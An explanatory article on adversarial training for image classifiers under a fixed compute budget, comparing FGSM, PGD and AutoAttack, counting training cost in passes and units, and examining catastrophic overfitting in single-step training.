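# Choosing adversarial attacks for training under a fixed compute budget

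## Adversarial training and how its cost is counted

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model more resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the model answer wrongly. During training, an attack algorithm alters the model's inputs, and the model learns to give the correct answer anyway. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) counts the method among the few defences for these networks that still worked after stronger attacks broke many others in 2018. Its drawback is that the attack has to run the network again at every step, and the paper estimates that training a robust network takes 3 to 30 times as long as training an ordinary one. Anyone with a fixed amount of compute therefore has to divide it between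 the attack and the learning.

### Adversarial examples and the threat model

The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, recognised the panda with 57.7% confidence. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) then shifted the photograph's colour values by about the smallest amount that an 8-bit image file can record. The photograph looks the same to a person, but the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

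The attack calculates whether raising or lowering each colour value makes the network's answer worse, then moves all the values in the harmful direction at once. A picture at GoogLeNet's resolution has about 150,000 such values, so individually invisible changes add up to a large change in the output. Random noise of the same size would have had almost no effect, because the effects of its small changes mostly cancel out.

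Training against such alterations requires a threat model, which specifies the alterations an attack may make. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a set S of allowed perturbations, where a perturbation δ is the change that the attack adds to the input x. Most work on images takes S to be the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, which contains every δ whose entries are all at most ε in absolute value. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual radius is 8/255. An attack can therefore change a colour value of 100, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, to anything between 92 and 108, and can change every other value in the picture by up to the same amount independently.

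### The objective and the attacks that approximate it

Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the loss L small on average, the loss being a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is for an input x with the correct label y. Mądry and colleagues put an adversary inside the average:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the maximum, usually called the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most given the current weights. The trainer solves the minimum by finding weights that keep the loss low even under the worst such perturbation. If one could solve the whole problem and the remaining loss were close to zero, no perturbation in S, whatever algorithm produced it, would fool the network on the data in question.

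Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, since the loss has many separate peaks within the ball. Training attacks approximate it by following the gradient, the list of numbers that tells how the loss responds to a small change in each input value. One update rule covers the attacks that matter most here:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Proj[ x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)) ]

The step size α sets how far each value moves, and the sign of the gradient sets whether it moves up or down. Proj brings the result back into the allowed set, which for the ℓ∞ ball means clipping each value to within ε of the original. Suppose a colour value started at 100, ε is 8, and the search has brought the value to 107. An upward step of 2 would take it to 109, so the projection clips it to 108.

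A single step with α = ε, starting from the unaltered image, is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. If the loss were a linear function of the input, a perturbation δ would change it by the dot product of δ and the gradient. Within the ball, this change is largest when each entry of δ is +ε or −ε, matching the sign of the corresponding gradient entry. FGSM therefore solves the inner maximisation exactly for a linear classifier. For a deep network, how close it comes to the maximum depends on how well the linear approximation holds across the whole distance ε.

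Repeating the rule K times with a smaller α gives projected gradient descent (PGD), and PGD-10 means ten steps. The attack recomputes the gradient after each step, so it can follow a loss that curves. It usually starts from a random point in the ball. A common setting for CIFAR-10 is ten steps of 2/255 with a radius of 8/255, which is enough for a colour value to cross its whole interval.

Once the attack has produced a perturbation δ, the optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on x + δ, as in ordinary training. Each update changes the weights slightly, so the attack has to start its search again for the next batch of images. This repeated search accounts for the extra compute.

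### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the trained model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack has altered them, and it means little without the name of the attack and the radius. Because an attack can miss a harmful perturbation that exists, robust accuracy under any particular attack is an upper bound on accuracy against the worst allowed perturbation. A stronger attack brings the bound closer to that accuracy.

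The attack used in training is a poor test of robustness, because the model may have learnt to resist only that attack. In *Fast Is Better Than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with plain FGSM. It reached 85.18% clean accuracy but 0.00% accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts. The classifier had undergone catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse in robustness that occurs mostly in single-step training, and testing with FGSM would have hidden it. When this happens, accuracy under FGSM can even rise above clean accuracy, according to *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026).

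PGD can miss adversarial perturbations and so make a model look more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. But Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that PGD misses perturbations on many other models. They gave two reasons. A fixed step size doesn't suit every model, and the gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, shrinks towards zero as the model's confidence in the correct class nears 100%. A defence can therefore look robust merely because its output scores are large. In one published CIFAR-10 model, almost every entry of the gradient was zero, which left PGD without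 a usable gradient until Croce and Hein divided the scores by a constant, a change that doesn't affect the model's decisions.

Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same algorithm on a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision;
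- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all and so cannot suffer from missing ones.

An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran these attacks on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

The gap between accuracy under PGD and accuracy under AutoAttack can be large enough to reverse a comparison. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with more than twenty methods. One single-step method, SSAT, kept 52.40% accuracy under PGD-10 and 51.46% under PGD-50, so forty extra steps lowered its accuracy by only about one point. Under AutoAttack, it fell to 38.33%. Plain PGD training scored 46.31% under PGD-50, about five points below SSAT, but 44.33% under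 AutoAttack, six points above it. Adding steps to an attack is no substitute for changing its loss and method, and robust accuracy measured only with PGD warrants some caution.

Perfect robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is probably unattainable at the usual radius of 8/255, because some perturbations of that size change what the image shows. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the images that AutoAttack had used to fool their best model. They estimate that the original label no longer fits about 10% of attacked images, and that people would classify about 90% correctly. Only three people took part, so these estimates are rough.

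Testing uses the same compute budget as training. In *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, Hou, Gao and Liu (2025) estimate that an evaluation with 20 to 100 PGD steps takes roughly 40 to 200 times as much compute as classifying the images. One way to save compute is to use PGD for the many intermediate checks and AutoAttack for the final figures. Bartoldson and colleagues did this with a 40-step PGD attack that used a better loss than cross-entropy. They note that the robust accuracy measured with such an attack tends to be about one point higher than with AutoAttack.

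### Counting in passes

Training compute is easiest to count in passes. A pass is one forward computation, which takes the input through the layers to the loss, followed by one backward computation, which takes gradients back through the layers. A standard weight update needs one pass and each attack step needs one more, so an update with K attack steps needs K + 1 passes. Shafahi and colleagues give this as the approximate compute for PGD training relative to standard training, and Wong and colleagues count an epoch (one run through the training data) of FGSM training as equal to two standard epochs. Others leave out the final update and say that PGD-10 training takes ten times as much compute as standard training.

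This count somewhat overstates the computation that long attacks need, because it includes work that an attack step can skip. In the forward pass, a network layer multiplies its input h by a matrix of weights W, which takes one matrix product. In the backward pass, the layer receives a gradient g from the layer above and can compute two more gradients from it. Multiplying g by the transpose of W gives the gradient with respect to the layer's input, which goes to the layer below and eventually reaches the pixels. Multiplying g by h gives the gradient with respect to the weights. All three products take about the same amount of arithmetic.

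If the forward pass, the gradient with respect to the input and the gradient with respect to the weights each take 1 unit of compute, a standard update takes 3 units. An attack step takes only 2, because it doesn't need the weight gradient. A K-step adversarial update therefore takes 2K + 3 units, which is 1 + 2K/3 times the compute of a standard update. This is 1.67 times for FGSM, 5.67 times for PGD-7 and 7.67 times for PGD-10. These figures assume that the program computes only input gradients during the attack. If it also computes the weight gradients and discards them, each attack step takes 3 units, and the full update takes K + 1 times the compute of a standard update.

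Bartoldson and colleagues measured a ten-step update with an automatic counter of floating-point operations and arrived at 27 forward passes' worth of arithmetic against 3 for a standard update, a ratio of 9. The formula gives 23 and a ratio of 7.67. They agree on the attack itself, which takes 20 units for ten steps. The difference comes from the loss. Bartoldson and colleagues train with TRADES, a loss that adds to the ordinary error on the clean image a penalty for any difference between the model's outputs on the clean and the attacked image. The clean image therefore has to go through the network too:

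- one forward pass supplies the clean output that the attack tries to move away from (1 unit);
- a second forward pass on the clean image goes into the loss (1 unit), although a more careful program could reuse the first;
- the backward pass covers two images where it would otherwise cover one (2 units).

These extra 4 units are the same however many steps the attack takes, so the percentage increase is larger for attacks with fewer steps. TRADES increases the compute per update by 17% with ten steps (from 23 units to 27) and would increase it by 80% with one step (from 5 to 9).

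The same arithmetic applies to language models. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text is commonly estimated to take 6ND floating-point operations, or 2ND for each of the three products. An attack step needs only two of the products, so it takes about 4ND. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) attack a language model's internal activations with eight PGD steps per update and estimate that the attack takes about two-thirds of the computation. Counting in units gives a slightly higher share, 16 of 22, if each update also trains on the clean input.

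### Time and memory

Training time depends on more than arithmetic, and neither count matches it exactly. On CIFAR-100, a hundred-class counterpart to CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues report 811 minutes for standard training, 2,053 for PGD-2 and 5,157 for PGD-7. The time rises almost linearly, by about 621 minutes per attack step. That is 77% of the standard training time, between the two-thirds implied by the unit count and the 100% implied by the pass count. Their CIFAR-10 times, 780 minutes for standard training and 5,418 for PGD-7, give 85% per step.

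*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions (2026)* uses a model of the same form, with a fixed term for a standard epoch and a further term for each attack step. Its timings imply roughly 5.5 seconds for the fixed term and 2.6 seconds per step, so each step took only about half as long as a standard epoch. The batches held just 30 examples, so data loading and other fixed overheads may have made up an unusually large part of the standard epoch, but the timings alone are not enough to tell.

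More processors speed up PGD only up to a point. They can split the images in a batch, but the steps for each image have to run one after another because each step starts from the perturbation that the previous step produced.

Some methods look cheap in passes and turn out expensive on the machine. The measurements by Pan and Yao contain several:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, seconds | CIFAR-10, peak memory (GB) | Tiny-ImageNet, seconds | Tiny-ImageNet, peak memory (GB) |
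|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1,996 | 1.39 | 8,109 | 4.56 |
| PGD | 6,954 | 1.30 | 28,575 | 4.47 |
| GradAlign (single-step) | 5,612 | 2.01 | 35,944 | 6.76 |
| FGSM-PGI (single-step) | 2,647 | 2.54 | 11,200 | 18.57 |

PGD takes about three and a half times as long as FGSM but needs no more memory, since each step can discard its intermediate results before the next begins. The unit count would give a ratio of 3.4 for seven steps and 4.6 for ten, but Pan and Yao do not state how many steps their PGD training used. GradAlign attacks with one step but also penalises the network when gradients at neighbouring points differ. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images, that penalty made it slower than PGD. FGSM-PGI starts each attack from information stored earlier in training, and on Tiny-ImageNet it needed four times as much memory as FGSM. On a small graphics card, memory may well be the first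 limit reached.

### A worked budget

At 3 units per update, 100 epochs of standard training use 300 units for every training image. With the same budget, FGSM training takes 5 units per update and can run for 60 epochs. PGD-7 takes 17 units, which allows about 18 epochs, and PGD-10 takes 23, which allows about 13. The last two columns of the table repeat the calculation with the pass count and with the CIFAR-100 timings of Shafahi and colleagues. The timing-based entries for FGSM and PGD-10 depend on the straight line holding at those points too.

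| Attack in training | Units per update | Cost relative to standard | Epochs, by units | Epochs, by passes | Epochs, by CIFAR-100 timings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| FGSM | 5 | 1.67 | 60 | 50 | 57 |
| PGD-2 | 7 | 2.33 | 43 | 33 | 40 |
| PGD-7 | 17 | 5.67 | 18 | 13 | 16 |
| PGD-10 | 23 | 7.67 | 13 | 9 | 12 |

With the TRADES loss, the budget would cover only 11 epochs of PGD-10 training, counted in units. The counting method also affects the comparison between attacks. FGSM gets 5.5 times as many epochs as PGD-10 by passes and 4.6 times as many by units, so the coarser count by passes overstates the single-step attack's advantage. On any of the counts, the budget allows either roughly 60 epochs against a weak attack or between 10 and 20 against a strong one.

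Attack strength and number of epochs are also not the only quantities open to change. Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Data Pruning*, write the running time as a product:

total cost ∝ N × M × E

where N is the number of passes per example, M the number of training examples and E the number of epochs. In the finer units N becomes 2K + 3, and one can add a factor c for the cost of a single forward pass, which grows with the size of the network:

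total cost = (2K + 3) × c × M × E

Because the total is fixed, increasing one factor requires reducing at least one other. Switching from FGSM to PGD-7 multiplies the first factor by 3.4. This can be offset by training for fewer epochs (as in the table), using a smaller network, or training on fewer images.

Different combinations of these factors can use the same compute but produce different levels of robustness. In single-step training on CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues dropped a random 60% of the images at the third epoch, which cut training time from 30 minutes to 16 but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.6% to 33.5%. To find better trade-offs, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws, equations that predict robustness from the size of the network and the amount and quality of the data. The number of passes can also be fractional. Hou and colleagues count the compute for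 each attack step by layer and recompute a layer only where its input has changed enough since the previous step. They report comparable results from adversarial training at 30% of the original budget.

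## Single-step attacks

A single-step attack allows more training epochs on the same compute budget. Whether the extra epochs are worthwhile depends on how close one step comes to the worst perturbation in the ball.

### Deriving FGSM

FGSM comes from replacing the loss near the input with a linear approximation. For a small perturbation δ,

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g · δ, where g = ∇ₓL(θ, x, y)

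The first term on the right does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to maximise g · δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … while keeping every |δᵢ| at or below ε. The limit on one entry does not affect the others, so the attacker can maximise each product separately. The largest possible value of gᵢδᵢ is ε|gᵢ|, which occurs at δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ). Together, the entries give

δ = ε · sign(g)

and a predicted rise in the loss of ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. A colour value with a tiny gradient moves just as far as one with a large gradient, because under an ℓ∞ limit there is nothing to gain by holding it back.

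### Why it is exact for a linear classifier

A linear classifier with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, computes a score w · x + b and predicts the class from its sign. The margin m = y(w · x + b) is positive when the prediction is correct. Logistic regression fits w and b by minimising the loss log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which falls as m grows.

A perturbation changes the margin by y(w · δ). By the argument above, the change is most harmful at δ = −εy · sign(w), which leaves

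worst-case margin = y(w · x + b) − ε‖w‖₁

The attack thus lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. FGSM finds exactly this perturbation, because the gradient of the loss with respect to x is a positive multiple of −yw. The loss is nonlinear, but it depends on x only through the margin, so the perturbation that lowers the margin most also raises the loss most.

The attack lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so many small changes can have a large combined effect. If an image has 784 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, the average absolute weight is 0.02 and ε is 0.25, the margin falls by 0.25 × 0.02 × 784 = 3.92. A margin of 3 would drop to −0.92, and the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class would drop from 95% to 28%. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 to attack a logistic regression model that told handwritten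 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

Adversarial training of such a model needs no attack algorithm, since one can put the worst-case margin directly into the loss and minimise log(1 + e^(−m + ε‖w‖₁)). This resembles L¹ weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. Here the penalty is inside the logarithm, so unlike weight decay, it fades once the margin m is much larger than ε‖w‖₁.

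### Where the approximation fails

The loss of a deep network is not a function of one linear score, and FGSM ignores the second-order term in its expansion, ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The predicted rise in loss grows in proportion to the radius ε, but the ignored term grows with ε², so the approximation gets worse as the radius increases. This is consistent with the observation by Mądry and colleagues that at small radii the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find perturbations close to those of PGD.

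A single large step can overshoot and lower the loss it was meant to raise. Suppose an input has one value, changing that value by t changes the loss by 6t − t², and ε is 8. The slope at the start is positive, so FGSM raises the value by the full 8, which lowers the loss by 16 and makes the input easier to classify. PGD with steps of 2 moves to t = 2, then to t = 4, where the slope is negative, and then back to t = 2. It keeps alternating between these two points, where the loss is 8 higher than at the start, close to the maximum increase of 9 at t = 3.

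Many image classifiers are built from ReLU units, which output either zero or their input. These networks are piecewise linear, so their non-linearity comes from gradient changes at the borders between pieces. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random directions. This counts against Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples, which assumed that networks behave almost linearly near an input. FGSM can still fool a network without finding the maximum loss, but training requires more than a successful attack because it aims for low loss everywhere in the ball of allowed perturbations.

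### First results, on digits and on ImageNet

Before FGSM, finding adversarial examples required an optimisation too slow to repeat throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on the MNIST handwritten digits with a loss that gave equal weight to clean images and their FGSM versions. Its error rate on FGSM examples at ε = 0.25 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of ±ε on every pixel left the error rate at 86.2%, so the direction of the perturbation mattered, not only its size. The tests also used FGSM, so they did not show how the network would fare against a stronger attack.

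Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied the method to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They trained Inception v3, an image classifier from Google, on 50 machines and replaced half of each batch with attacked images. Training with a fixed ε made the network robust only at that value, so they drew a new ε for each image, up to 16 on the 0–255 scale. They preferred a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

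Adversarial training raised accuracy against the single-step attack used in training from 27.2% to 74.5% at ε = 8, and lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. Against an iterated version of that attack, the adversarially trained network scored 3.0% and an ordinary one 1.8%. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterated attacks, but this took a lot of compute and brought no benefit. They suggested that robustness to iterated attacks might require much larger models. The following year, Mądry and colleagues did get robustness from PGD training, though on smaller images.

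### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained with ordinary FGSM instead, the network correctly classified 76.6% of clean images but 88.7% of images perturbed by FGSM at ε = 8. They called this unexpected gain in accuracy "label leaking". FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, and the network learns to infer the label from the perturbation.

The linear classifier shows how this is possible. Its worst perturbation, −εy · sign(w), is one of only two fixed patterns, one for each class, so a model that recognised the pattern could identify the class without using the rest of the image. A deep network's perturbations vary from image to image, but a single step still changes the image in a simple, predictable way. With the least-likely-class attack, which does not use the true label, accuracy was lower on attacked images (73.4%) than on clean ones (77.3%). The effect also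 disappeared with iterated attacks, presumably because their output is more varied.

Later work complicates this explanation. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the effect even for attacks made without the true label, and attributes it to single-step training, which changes the network so that a short move along the gradient sign can lower the loss. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, find that the FGSM perturbations of collapsed networks contain patterns that reveal the class, which is closer to the original explanation.

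Mądry and colleagues found the same reversal on CIFAR-10, where a wide network trained with FGSM had an accuracy of 90.3% on clean images, 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD.

### The random step began as an attack

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) examined the Inception v3 network from the ImageNet experiments and found that adversarial training had weakened the attack more than it had strengthened the network. At ε = 16/256, FGSM-style perturbations computed on the network itself fooled it on 26.6% of test images, while perturbations computed on a different, undefended network fooled it on 36.3%. An attacker with access to the network's own gradient should do better, but the network's loss had become so sharply curved close to each image that the gradient there poorly predicted the loss farther away.

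Their R+FGSM attack leaves that region before computing the gradient. It moves every colour value up or down at random by ε/2, then takes a gradient step of ε/2 from the new point. This requires only one gradient. With the least-likely-class version of the step, it raised the trained network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%, while a two-step iterated attack without the random move reached 58.3%. On the undefended Inception v3, the two-step attack was stronger, with an error rate of 86.3% against 80.0% for the random move and one gradient step. A random first move therefore helped the attacker more than a first step along the gradient only on the trained network.

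Tramèr and colleagues also trained a network on MNIST with R+FGSM. It reached more than 90% accuracy under R+FGSM but 18.0% under PGD with 20 steps. They instead adopted training with perturbations computed on other, fixed networks. This improved resistance to attackers who cannot see the model's weights, but not to iterated attacks by attackers who can.

### The algorithm of 2020

Wong and colleagues came back to the random start after looking at "free" adversarial training, which carries each perturbation over to the next attack. They suspected that it worked because the attack did not start from zero. For each training image x with label y, their algorithm runs as follows:

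1. Draw every entry of δ independently from the uniform distribution between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ and replace δ with δ + α · sign(gradient).
3. Clip every entry of δ to the interval from −ε to ε.
4. Update the weights θ using the loss on x + δ.

Suppose ε is 8, α is 10 and a colour value starts at 100. If the random draw is +3 and the gradient points up, the step takes the value to 113 and clipping brings it back to 108. If the draw is −5, the step takes the value to 105 and clipping changes nothing. On average, 62.5% of values end 8 away from the original and the rest end between 2 and 8 away, all in the direction of the gradient.

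*Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) gives one formula for all three attacks. Each starts at η, adds α · sign(gradient at x + η), and clips the result if necessary. The attacks differ in where a colour value can end up.

| Attack | Start η | Step α | Final change in a colour value |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0 | ε | −ε or +ε |
| R+FGSM | −ε/2 or +ε/2, at random | ε/2 | −ε, 0 or +ε |
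| Wong and colleagues | uniform from −ε to ε | 1.25ε | 0.25ε to ε, in the gradient's direction |

Wong and colleagues trained MNIST networks at ε = 0.3, with ten random seeds per setting, to find out which difference mattered. R+FGSM gave 34.58% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 36 points, because some runs worked and others failed completely. Doubling only its step size, to ε, gave 26.53%. Switching only to the uniform start gave 72.92%, and making both changes gave 86.21% with a standard deviation of 0.75 points. The uniform start accounts for most of the gain, and adding the longer step made the results consistent across seeds.

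### The CIFAR-10 results

The main experiment used a small residual network, PreAct ResNet-18, on one consumer graphics card at ε = 8/255. Every run in the table except the last used half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls over a few dozen epochs. Both speed-ups came from DAWNBench, a competition in fast training. Robust accuracy is accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts, except in the last row.

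| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start, α = 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.37 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.89 |
| FGSM, start from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.21 |
| FGSM, random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.33 |
| FGSM, random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.17 |
| FGSM, random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.06 |
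| The same, stopped early | 70.93% | 40.38% | 8.81 |
| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |
| PGD-7, as published in 2017 | 87.30% | 45.80% | 4,965.71 |

Starting from a random perturbation raised robust accuracy from zero to 44.01% without adding training time. Starting from another batch's perturbation worked nearly as well, though it is unrelated to the new images. The step size was just as important. At α = 16/255, a step crosses the whole range of allowed perturbations, so every perturbation value ends at the limit wherever it started, and robust accuracy was again zero. Both failures were cases of catastrophic overfitting, which early stopping can partly avoid.

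Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped because it made training cover the whole ball and not only its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tested that idea in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* by pushing every PGD perturbation to a corner. Training this way gave 50.64% robust accuracy, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training, so perturbations inside the ball were not essential.

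They proposed that the random start helps because it makes perturbations smaller, which improves the linear approximation. With a random start and α = 10/255, the root-mean-square change to a colour value is about 7.1, compared with 8 for plain FGSM. FGSM with a zero start and a step of 7/255 reached 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% they measured with the random start, both with early stopping. Smaller perturbations cannot be the whole explanation, because de Jorge and colleagues later avoided collapse with larger ones.

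### Was it as effective as PGD?

The abstract of Wong and colleagues' 2020 paper describes FGSM training with a random start as "as effective as PGD-based training". Its 46.06% is slightly above the 45.80% published for PGD training in 2017. The older figure came from a wider network and a weaker test, PGD with 20 steps and no restarts, so the comparison if anything understates the single-step result.

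Their own PGD run is the better comparison because it used the same network, speed-ups and test. PGD-7 reached 50.69%, 4.6 points more than the best single-step result, but took 5.7 times as long, partly because it trained for 40 epochs instead of 30. Each epoch took about 4.2 times as long, slightly more than the factor of 4 expected from the number of passes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a similar gap of 4.9 points, with 45.60% for their method and 50.48% for PGD-10.

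The speed advantage is smaller when both methods are trained to the same robustness. FGSM reached 45% in 15 epochs and 6.34 minutes, while PGD-7 took 10 epochs and 17.49 minutes, or 2.8 times as long. At that speed, PGD-7 could complete only about seven epochs in the 12 minutes of the best FGSM run, too few to reach 45%. On this hardware, FGSM was the better choice for a budget of 12 minutes, and PGD was better for anyone who had 69 minutes and wanted more than 46%.

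The claim holds up better on MNIST, where FGSM training gave 88.77% robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 and PGD training gave 89.90%. For small networks at ε = 0.1, Wong and colleagues could also calculate the exact share of images that no allowed perturbation would fool, which was 96.8% with FGSM training and 96.7% with PGD training. Their ImageNet experiments compared FGSM training only with "free" training, not with PGD. At ε = 2/255, FGSM training reached 43.43% robust accuracy in 12 hours, while "free" training reached 43.28% in 52 hours.

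The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet figures date from 2020 or earlier and come from PGD tests. Pan and Yao have since compared fast training methods under uniform conditions. The random start is still used, for example in the 2026 method of Teymourian and colleagues, but it works only within a limited range of radii. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, it raised the largest radius at which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, and robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. In de Jorge and colleagues' experiments, training with the random start already failed at 8/255.

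## Why single-step training can collapse and how the collapse is prevented

Catastrophic overfitting is the main risk of using single-step attacks on a small compute budget. A network can stay robust for twenty epochs and then lose that robustness within one, while the metrics usually logged during training stay level or improve.

### The collapse in a training run

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked a plain FGSM training run on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, and accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD never exceeded 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so a single step had worked almost as well as an iterated attack.

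Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated this kind of training and saved the weights every 25 batches. The collapse took 75 batches. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under PGD-10 dropped from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Images the network had classified by a narrow margin lost robustness first. About 16% of the initially robust images lost it at least 100 batches before the median image, and the order was similar in a second, independently trained network (rank correlation 0.48).

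Clean accuracy rises because the training attack no longer makes the images harder to classify. From then on, training proceeds much as it would on clean images, without the loss of clean accuracy that adversarial training usually causes.

### How the loss surface bends

Early in training, the loss gradient is almost constant within the ball of allowed perturbations, so the FGSM step ends at a point of high loss. Training lowers the loss at that point. As long as the loss surface stays nearly linear, this also lowers the loss between the clean image and the end of the step. But a flexible network can also learn a curved loss surface, where the loss is low at both ends of the step and high in between.

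In the one-dimensional example from the previous section, where the loss changes by 6t − t², a step of 8 passes over the peak. The weight update uses only the loss at t = 8, which is already low, so the update does little to flatten the peak, and the next attack on the same image passes over it again.

Teymourian and colleagues found such a region by taking a collapsed network that had been trained at 8/255 and attacking it with FGSM steps of different sizes. Its accuracy was high for a step of 6/255 but dropped sharply for a step of 2/255. Many full-size steps also ended at a lower loss than they started from, which explains how accuracy under FGSM can exceed clean accuracy. An attack that takes enough small steps can find the high loss that a full-size step skips over.

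### Explanations of the collapse

Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the failure to a loss of local linearity. They measure it with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the ball around it:

E[ cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ], with every entry of η uniform from −ε to ε

The cosine is 1 if the loss is linear in the ball and close to 0 if the two gradients are nearly at right angles. In their run, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch of the collapse.

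To see what had changed inside a network, they trained a tiny one with a single layer of four convolutional filters. It also collapsed, around epoch 6 at ε = 10/255, so collapse does not require a deep network. One filter had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that amplifies noise. Its output on clean images was mostly negative, so the ReLU units after it output zero. Adding a little random noise activated nearly half of these units and completely changed the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

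Researchers could not identify particular filters responsible for the collapse in a ResNet-18. Pan also found that the change was spread widely through the weights. Restoring the most altered parts to their earlier values raised PGD-10 accuracy from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse.

The linearity account also explains why FGSM training works at first. A network with random initial weights has high gradient alignment (0.85 for the ResNet-18), so the single step starts out accurate. The account explains less well why training later moves to weights where the step fails.

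Teymourian and colleagues attribute collapse to the fixed size of the step. If every perturbation has the same magnitude, the network can lower the loss at that distance alone, which they call "epsilon overfitting". The uneven accuracy at different step sizes fits this explanation, but a fixed size is not enough to cause collapse. Plain FGSM at small radii and PGD confined to the corners of the ball also use perturbations of fixed size, and neither collapsed in the earlier results. The fixed step seems to do harm only when it is also too long for the linear approximation to be accurate.

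Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to training images so that the network later assigns any image with the trigger to a chosen class. "Unlearnable" data is an even closer parallel. Every training image carries such a pattern and keeps its correct label, and a network trained on these images learns the patterns and does poorly on clean images. In FGSM training, the attack would supply the pattern. Zhao and colleagues regard this pattern as a weak trigger because a collapsed network still classifies clean images fairly well.

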